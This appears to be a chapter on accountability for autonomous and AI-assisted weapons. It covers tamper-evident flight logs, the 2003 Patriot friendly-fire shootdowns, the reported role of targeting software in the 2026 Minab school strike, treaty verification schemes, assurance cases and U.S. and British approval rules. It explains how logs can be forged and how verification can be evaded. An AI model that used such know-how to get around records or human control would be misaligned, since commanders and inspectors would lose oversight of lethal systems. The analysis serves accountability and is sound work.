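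The record has to include vehicles the munition rejected. In the earlier example, it hit a crane in minute 31 partly because it had rejected a real radar in minute 10. The times should also come from synchronised clocks. If the crew's clock runs three seconds slow, a stop order that came too late to halt a dive may appear to have come in time.

Records can help prevent deaths by revealing a fault, if somebody corrects it quickly enough. During the 1991 Gulf War, data from Israeli Patriot batteries showed that the air-defence system's tracking drifted when its computer ran for hours without a restart. According to a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, corrected software reached Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, the day after a battery there failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than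 100 hours. American commanders had data recorders but chose not to attach them because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down.

### A munition that destroys its own memory

An airliner's flight recorder usually survives a crash because engineers put it in a strong case, but a munition's memory sits next to a warhead, so the explosion would probably destroy it. Designers could have the munition eject a memory chip before impact, but the chip would land in enemy territory, where the crew probably couldn't fetch it and the enemy might. The enemy could then read any unencrypted data, as Ukrainian officials did when they learned from one Russian drone's memory which targets it was built to attack.

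The munition can instead transmit its record during the flight. Scores, positions and conditions need only 8 kilobits a second, at 100 bytes per cycle and ten cycles a second. The specification also requires five pictures before a dive, which total about 250 kilobytes if they are uncompressed and measure 224 by 224 pixels. A link that carries 100 kilobits a second (an invented figure) would need 20 seconds to send them, but the dive lasts eight. The designers could compress the pictures to less than 40% of their size or have the munition send each one as the camera takes it.

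Transmitting also helps the enemy find the munition, and it doesn't work under jamming. Designers could prevent the munition from diving until the crew's station confirms that it has the pictures, but then a jammer would prevent every attack. Without that rule, investigators of a jammed flight have only the launch records and whatever they can learn on the ground.

### A log that reveals later changes

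If the record reaches the crew's station and shows a score of 0.96 just before the dive, below the threshold of 0.97, somebody could hide the fault by changing one digit.

Engineers can make such changes detectable with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint whatever the file's size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

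In a tamper-evident log, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

new fingerprint = H(new record, previous fingerprint)

A toy version of H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new record and keeps the remainder after division by 97. If the first calculation uses 10 as the previous fingerprint, the log looks like this before and after the edit:

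| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Edited record | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera score, in hundredths | 96 | 18 | 97 | 19 |
| Seconds since the last radar signal | 4 | 77 | 4 | 11 |
| Dive started (1 means yes) | 1 | 60 | 1 | 51 |

When the forger changed one record, all three fingerprints changed. The toy example has only 97 possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find another edit that brings the last one back to 60. Finding such an edit is not feasible with SHA-256.

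A forger who controls the whole log can still edit it and recalculate every fingerprint, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the fingerprints. The munition could send its latest fingerprint, only 32 bytes, once a second to a headquarters outside the crew's unit. An investigator would then recalculate the chain and compare it with the fingerprints at headquarters.

Even an unaltered log shows only what the munition recorded, including any mistakes by its sensors or its network. It also can't prove that the software made every entry it should have. If the software numbers its entries and writes one in every cycle, a gap in the middle is obvious. But if a programmer never set it up to record commands from a second radio, the log would look complete without them. And if the log stops three seconds before impact, jamming may have cut off the rest, or somebody may have deleted entries made after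 the last fingerprint that headquarters received.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks, and its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, established that a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the aircraft appeared on its system. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew checked for the electronic reply that friendly aircraft send and got none. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

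The board found several causes. The rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information from other units. Their training had focused on recognising general threats and reacting fast, and less on false alarms.

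Two days later an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to have locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in more detail in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before anything could fire. On 2 April an officer saw the supposed missile and ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If that account is right, a safeguard adopted after the first accident left the crew thinking they could still decide whether to fire. An investigator whose record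 included the order but not the mode could easily conclude that the officer had meant to fire.

In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between Patriots and other air-defence units, and a way of operating that left too much to the computer. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Iraq launched only a few missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At a hypothetical rate of one fatal mistake per million observations, two million observations would lead to two shootdowns on average, and no practical number of live trials would have ruled out such a rate.

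The board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in 2017 that training still lagged behind the technical repairs. A crew that approves launches only in name adds little protection, even with better displays.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and at least 95 wounded. Just Security, an American law journal, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. A Tomahawk flies to a location people give it. Nothing published suggests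 that the missile chose the school by itself, so the question about AI concerns the software that helped people choose targets.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the Americans had not done "everything feasible" to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It asked American officials for information and got no reply. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

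Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from leaks. In July, 25 senators summarised the press reports in a letter, with the caveat "if accurate" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). An analyst had apparently noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. The system also displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, but people reportedly ignored them to save time.

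AI's reported role concerns the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike each target and drew up attack plans. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The same article reports that investigators examined whether any AI was to blame.

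Accounts differ on what led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the staff who compile target lists over many years. They said AI would probably have noticed the new walls and separate entrance in satellite pictures. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a later Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven's recommendations for the first day of the war included the site, that some staff trusted those recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

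Both accounts can be true. People may have left a wrong label in the database, and Maven may then have presented it as if it had just been checked. That would weaken the claim that AI was unlikely to make this mistake, because software that relies on an outdated label will repeat it. Software that compares old and new pictures might have caught the change, but Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

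It is unknown whether Maven's recommendation made any difference, since a site already on a target list might have been struck anyway. It is also not public whether Claude processed anything about the school, who dismissed the warnings, or how long the final reviewers looked. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper has said that humans always make the final decisions, but that would be true even if a reviewer approved the strike after a glance. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

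Investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) assessed the strike's legality in November from the available evidence. A useful record of the decision would include the database entry as it stood that day, the date of the last image it was based on, Maven's output, and each warning with the name of whoever dismissed it. But a record helps only if it reaches the people who decide. If the reports are right, the correct information about the school was stored in a military computer for nearly seven years. The munition's list of clinics could fail in the same way, and a perfect log of the flight would show no sign of this except the date on the list.

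### Checking what another state's weapons do

Investigators from the attacker's own military can ask for the logs, but other states usually can't. This makes it much harder to verify whether a state is keeping a treaty than to investigate an accident.

If a treaty banned weapons that choose their own targets but allowed remotely piloted ones, an inspector could count the aircraft at a base and photograph their bomb racks. But an aircraft that waits for a pilot's command today could attack by itself tomorrow after a software change. Few armed forces would let inspectors read the program, and one that did could load another after they left. Hardware can occasionally show that a pilot is not in control. A drone with no means of receiving commands, such as the ones that Ukrainian officials described after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, cannot have a pilot approving its targets in flight, but an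 antenna does not prove that a drone has one.

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It also recommended looking for technical means of verification.

Two physicists had already proposed one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accepted that nobody can prove in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They suggested checking afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, sets out the scheme in more detail:

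1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A device called a glass box, whose design is open to all parties, stores a fingerprint of that record with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the aircraft, which also notes when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
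4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the fingerprints. The full record stays with the state that made the attack.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks at random, or because of a complaint, and ask for the records. They recalculate each fingerprint and compare it with the one they hold.

A state that invented a human operator after a complaint would be caught, because its new record would not match the old fingerprint. The scheme is much weaker against a state that prepares its deception in advance. Software could choose every target and wait for a soldier to press a button, and the record would then contain a real person's command. Inspectors might notice that the soldier approved 30 strikes in a minute. Altmann likewise suggests looking for reactions too fast for people, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

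A state might also keep some aircraft without glass boxes. Inspectors would then need battlefield evidence, such as a crater with no matching fingerprint, and would have to establish whose weapon made it.

Armed forces are likely to object most strongly to the loss of secrecy. The fingerprints themselves reveal very little, and Gubrud and Altmann call them "strings of gibberish", but the times stored with them would reveal when and how often a state attacked. A very short record would also be unsafe. If a fingerprint covered only a target's position to the nearest 10 metres in the munition's square, an enemy could try all million positions on a laptop until one matched. Adding a long random number to the record before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

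Opening the full record reveals much more, including how sharp the cameras are and how operators search. A delay of several months makes the location of a battle harmless to reveal, but the cameras' capabilities would still be sensitive. A state could ask to blur the pictures, but that would change the fingerprint. The glass box would have to store separate fingerprints for the pictures, the commands and the times, so that the state could open one part and keep the rest closed. Even then, governments may refuse. In October, Congress was still asking the Pentagon when it would publish the Minab findings, and foreign inspectors would presumably have to wait longer. Altmann regards political will as the main problem and the cost as negligible.

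The scheme fits a ban on autonomous weapons better than rules that permit some of them. No operator chooses the hypothetical munition's target, so there is no targeting command to seal. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself should send the information from before the attack to the control station, but says the rules still need to be worked out. A treaty that limited where and when such munitions could attack might require the crew to seal the permitted square, the time limit and the target profile at launch. If the munition then hit a crane, the other side could measure the position of the wreck and ask to see the sealed square. The crew would have to seal exactly one set of limits for each munition's serial number. Otherwise, it could seal ten different squares and later open whichever one contained the crane.

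Recent research on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Three depend on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but expect that states could evade the hardware checks until much more research is done. Those checks might detect the training of a very large military model, but they would miss the munition's network, which runs on one small computer and needs far less computing to train.

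Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could also help check weapons, although how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann expected that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need development and testing on a scale that would be hard to hide. That may still be true of swarms meant to attack warships, but it is less convincing for small drones. Ukrainian developers have shown how quickly a team can adapt recognition software during a war, and a few engineers could prepare an autonomous mode without conspicuous testing.

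## Legal review and the decision to field a weapon

A government reviewing its own munition can inspect code and test results that it would hide from foreign inspectors. It still has to combine evidence from engineers who proved properties of the software, testers who counted false alarms, and lawyers who read the target profile, and someone must judge whether that evidence is enough to justify fielding the weapon.

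### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and lists the assumptions. Oil and nuclear companies have long written similar documents, called safety cases, and Britain's armed forces require them for their equipment.

For the munition, the top claim might be that it is acceptable for attacking one type of radar vehicle over open country in dry weather. "Acceptable" includes the commander's limit of one wrong vehicle in every 20 matches. The case could look like this (all the figures are invented):

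| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection a reviewer should raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks only inside the square and within the hour | Proof of the code that checks position and time; flights at the boundary | Its position is accurate to 30 m and the wind stays below 10 m/s | What happens if the enemy sends false navigation signals? |
| It wrongly matches at most one in 6,300 other vehicles | No false match among 18,900 different vehicles | Vehicles in the square resemble those in the test | How many were cranes, and who chose them? |
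| It does not dive near protected sites | Tests of the emblem detector; the stored list of clinics | The list is less than a day old | Does anyone add field hospitals when they move? |
| It obeys stop orders | Proof that an order survives a restart; timed trials | The order reaches the munition | How often does it arrive under jamming? |
| Crews launch it only in suitable places | An exercise in which crews accepted or refused 40 squares | Crews in combat have equally good maps | Were these ordinary crews or the developer's favourites? |
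| The army will notice if it starts to fail | Transmitted records; random checks of strike sites | Somebody can reach the sites | What about the strikes nobody could check? |

People can write such a document to justify a decision they have already made. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open". The last column of the table therefore matters most, and people who did not write the rest of the case should fill it in.

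### When one assumption fails

Suppose the square contains 20 cranes, the test included none, and the network mistakes one crane in ten for a radar. In a full search, the other 975 vehicles still produce about 0.15 false matches on average, but the cranes add two. With three correct matches, the share of matches that are wrong rises from 5% to about 42%. The test result is just as accurate, but it no longer supports the sub-claim.

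Crews also rely on this error rate when they decide where to launch, so they would accept squares they should refuse, even if they had read their instructions carefully. The commander's estimate of civilian harm would be too low for the same reason.

A reviewer's confidence in the top claim also depends heavily on the weakest sub-claim. If the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, the chance that all are true is about 74% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 70% if they are not. If the reviewer learns about the missing cranes and becomes only 50% sure of the second sub-claim, confidence in the whole case cannot exceed 50%, even after another thousand flights at the boundary.

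The reviewer could reject the munition, ask for tests with cranes, or narrow the top claim to places without building sites. Narrowing the claim is quick, but it adds the assumption that the crew's map shows every building site.

### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, whether it is indiscriminate by nature and whether it would cause severe, lasting damage to the environment. They judge the weapon by its expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse.

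In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out these reviews; in the United States, lawyers for the armed services do. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Only a minority of states appear to have a regular procedure, and Article 36 does not require states to publish the results.

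Lawyers reviewing a rifle can leave it to the person firing it to distinguish soldiers from civilians. An autonomous munition does part of that work itself, so its lawyers need to know how often it makes mistakes and in what surroundings. Two versions could have identical descriptions on paper even if one wrongly matches one vehicle in 100 and the other one in 6,300. To tell them apart, the lawyers need test data and someone who can explain how far to trust that data.

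The review is a fairly low bar, because the lawyers ask whether anybody could use the weapon lawfully. Even the worse version might pass if the army promised to launch it only into a closed military zone, and the lawyers can make that promise a condition of their approval. Whether the weapon is good enough to buy and hand to crews is a separate decision.

### Approval after an update

A review covers a particular weapon for a particular use. If either changes, officials have to work out which evidence still applies:

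| Change to the munition or its use | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling on the crew's screen | Very little | A check that the rest of the program is identical |
| A camera from another supplier | Recognition results | Recognition tests and some flights |
| A retrained network | All recognition results and the warnings to crews | Tests on unseen vehicles, flights and the legal review's factual findings |
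| Use in snow, with no change to the weapon | Results that depend on weather or background | Tests in snow and the review of expected use |
| Armed pickups as targets | Nearly everything | The whole assurance case and legal review |

The 2023 version of the American Directive 3000.09 similarly lets a variant of an approved weapon skip another senior review unless its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the original. Officials have to decide what counts as a substantial difference, which is hardest for a retrained network.

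Reviewers can save time by approving a procedure for updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some medical AI. A manufacturer states which changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. The munition's reviewers could similarly approve retraining on new pictures of the same radar, provided each version passed an agreed test.

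Frequent updates give bad versions many chances to pass the test. Suppose a network just over the permitted error rate has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit 20 such networks in a year, and each faces a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reviewers should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test harder as attempts add up.

If a weapon kept learning during use, lawyers could approve only the limits that a separate, unchanging component imposed on it, such as where and when the weapon could operate.

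### Reviewing while the engineers work

Wood and Hamilton think cutting paperwork cannot solve the timing problem, because testing a network can take longer than retraining it. If a review starts only when the weapon seems ready, officials end up examining an old version. Any defect they find may also force engineers to redo everything they have since built on that version.

One proposal is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. A company could consult them at any time, but the advisers could not impose extra requirements. If a lawyer pointed out in the first month that a munition's target profile could match an ambulance, engineers could change it in an afternoon. Two years later, the same change might require a new network and hundreds of flights. The advisers would help with the legal review, the testing and the senior policy review, since all three draw on much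 of the same evidence.

The proposal seems sensible for avoidable design mistakes, but if companies can choose whether to seek advice, the company that most needs it may never ask. An adviser who has worked beside the engineers for two years may also find it hard to tell the army that their product is unacceptable. A military could reduce that risk by barring advisers from approving anything they had worked on, and by requiring companies to disclose the warnings they rejected.

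Early advice also would not reduce the number of trials needed to support a given error rate. It would shorten the wait between finding a problem and fixing it, but a new version would still need testing with the cranes. Wood and Hamilton themselves say their idea is not a complete solution.

### The approval steps in the United States and Britain

Besides the legal review and testing, some American autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, set out who decides under Directive 3000.09:

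1. Before formal development, approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At this stage they can judge only the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place, and the three decide again. They now have test results and a full legal review.
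3. In an urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The Pentagon must then notify Congress within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

The munition would have to go through this process, but the Phalanx would not, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles and similar objects.

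The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it does not have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They suggest requiring updates, since a waiver for an emergency could otherwise continue for years without attracting attention.

The procedure may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Nearly three weeks after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the current rule as requiring a review before development and another before fielding.

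Britain's JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI, covers office software as well as weapons. As issued in November 2024, it requires each part of the defence ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers in the most serious cases. The legal review, safety approval and spending approval are separate requirements, so a British munition could pass its ethical assessment and still fail one of the others for lack of test data.

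### What the Senate committee proposed and what the final bill keeps

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the American procedure into law through its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The draft encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI but also set conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes.

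Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control and would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it. The Pentagon would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also banned using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

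The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, would check that weapons work as expected in realistic surroundings against enemies who adapt. This is better than requiring good results on a test range with no opposition, because testers would have to try decoys and jamming. But the reported wording, which requires a weapon to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", sets no limit on the number of failures.

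The munition would have trouble meeting some of the requirements. Nobody can supervise it or take manual control during jamming, so officials would have to decide whether an automatic abort after two minutes is an adequate fail-safe. Its records could include the camera's pictures, the scores and the five conditions for a dive, but they could hardly include the network's "logic" unless the Pentagon accepted a list of scores as logic.

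The incident repository may be the most useful part. If one unit reported that its munition had nearly attacked a crane, every other unit could learn of the problem before anyone died. The repository works only if units report near misses, and they might not if they expect to be punished or to lose a weapon they like.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. The Senate version prescribed much more but did not directly address waivers, so it was unclear whether officials could still skip the review in an emergency.

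A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Such votes normally need 60 in favour. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released a final version on 8 December.

That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps a Senate section on an alternative way of testing designated programmes and a House section on a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. It also has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. All three are in the title on research and testing. The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons were in a later title of its bill, among the provisions on AI, so the testing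 title does not show whether negotiators kept them.

The Pentagon can change rules in a directive more easily than rules in an act. It can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, as long as it briefs Congress within 30 days, but it would need Congress to pass any change to an act.

### Fewer testers and more urgency

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. Its director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. The services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and publishes its own assessments. For example, it reported failed firings of the radar-hunting AARGM-ER missile, which the missile's managers might have described more favourably.

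In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's text would give the office the added job of checking autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies. With a third of the money, it probably could not do that well unless the services did the work and DOT&E mostly read their reports.

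Meanwhile, the demand for speed has grown. In June, Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth had written in a January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal Pentagon memo sets out a plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress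 does not act.

The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the head of that command would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. A committee staffer described the powers more modestly to Breaking Defense (2026), as "some test and evaluation authorities". Either way, an officer whose job is to get drones to the troops quickly would have a say in whether the drones passed their tests. The officer would know what troops need and could arrange realistic trials, but somebody outside the command should judge the results.

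Officials reply that delay also kills people. An enemy can change its drones within weeks, and soldiers die while a defence against them awaits approval. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

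The argument holds in some cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new interceptor would save five soldiers a month, and testing would delay its use by three months, so 15 soldiers would die whom it could have saved. The interceptor might have a fault that would bring down a friendly transport aircraft with 60 people aboard unless testing revealed it. If the chance of that fault is one in ten, testing prevents six deaths on average, fewer than the 15 caused by the delay, so the army should field the interceptor now. If the chance is one in three, testing prevents 20 deaths on average, and the army should wait.

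Officials who skip the tests have to guess at that chance. They can look at how often earlier weapons had serious faults, and the record of the AARGM-ER and the Patriot suggests that the chance is not tiny. They also have to consider that the interceptor may not work, in which case waiting causes no extra deaths. Often they can avoid the choice by fielding a few interceptors where no friendly aircraft fly and continuing the tests elsewhere.

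Critics worry that the checks on these weapons are weakening as the weapons become harder to assess. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the steps in Congress but thought important gaps in civilian protection remained. In October, the Center for American Progress called for strong safeguards in the final bill in its paper *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

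Some independent testing remains. DOT&E still exists, and the services have test agencies separate from their developers, but those agencies answer to the same service chiefs who want the weapons. The officials' argument supports faster testing, with more ranges and testers, much better than it supports cutting the number of testers. It is also stronger for weapons that shoot at drones in mid-air than for one that must find target vehicles among buses and ambulances.

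### Who may set the acceptable error rate

The assurance case depends on the commander's limit on wrong matches. Testers can measure whether the munition meets that limit, and lawyers can say that some limits would be unlawful, but neither has special knowledge of how many mistaken strikes a country should accept in exchange for destroying enemy radars.

The manufacturer has an interest in a loose limit on the error rate. A commander knows the military situation best, but may accept a rate on the night before an air raid that would seem reckless a week later. It seems better for a minister or defense secretary, who answers to elected representatives, to set a maximum for each type of weapon. Commanders could then require a lower rate for a particular launch but not allow a higher one. Civilians have the most at stake and no say in the limit, so the duty to take every feasible precaution has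 to apply even when the weapon is well within it.

No state appears to have published a maximum rate of wrong attacks for an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires the level of confidence in a weapon to match the consequences of its failures, but gives no figure. Governments can argue that a number would help an enemy work out how many decoys to build. That is a good reason to keep detailed test results secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the maximum, which shows only the worst performance the government would tolerate. Governments may also fear news reports that a minister has approved killing the wrong people, for example, one time in 20.

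Governments do publish limits for other dangerous machines. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's system less than once in a billion flight hours. In 2008 the Pentagon announced that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in November 2017 because it did not have enough weapons that met the limit and did not want to give up the old ones. Because the limit was public, legislators and campaigners could see what the Pentagon had abandoned.
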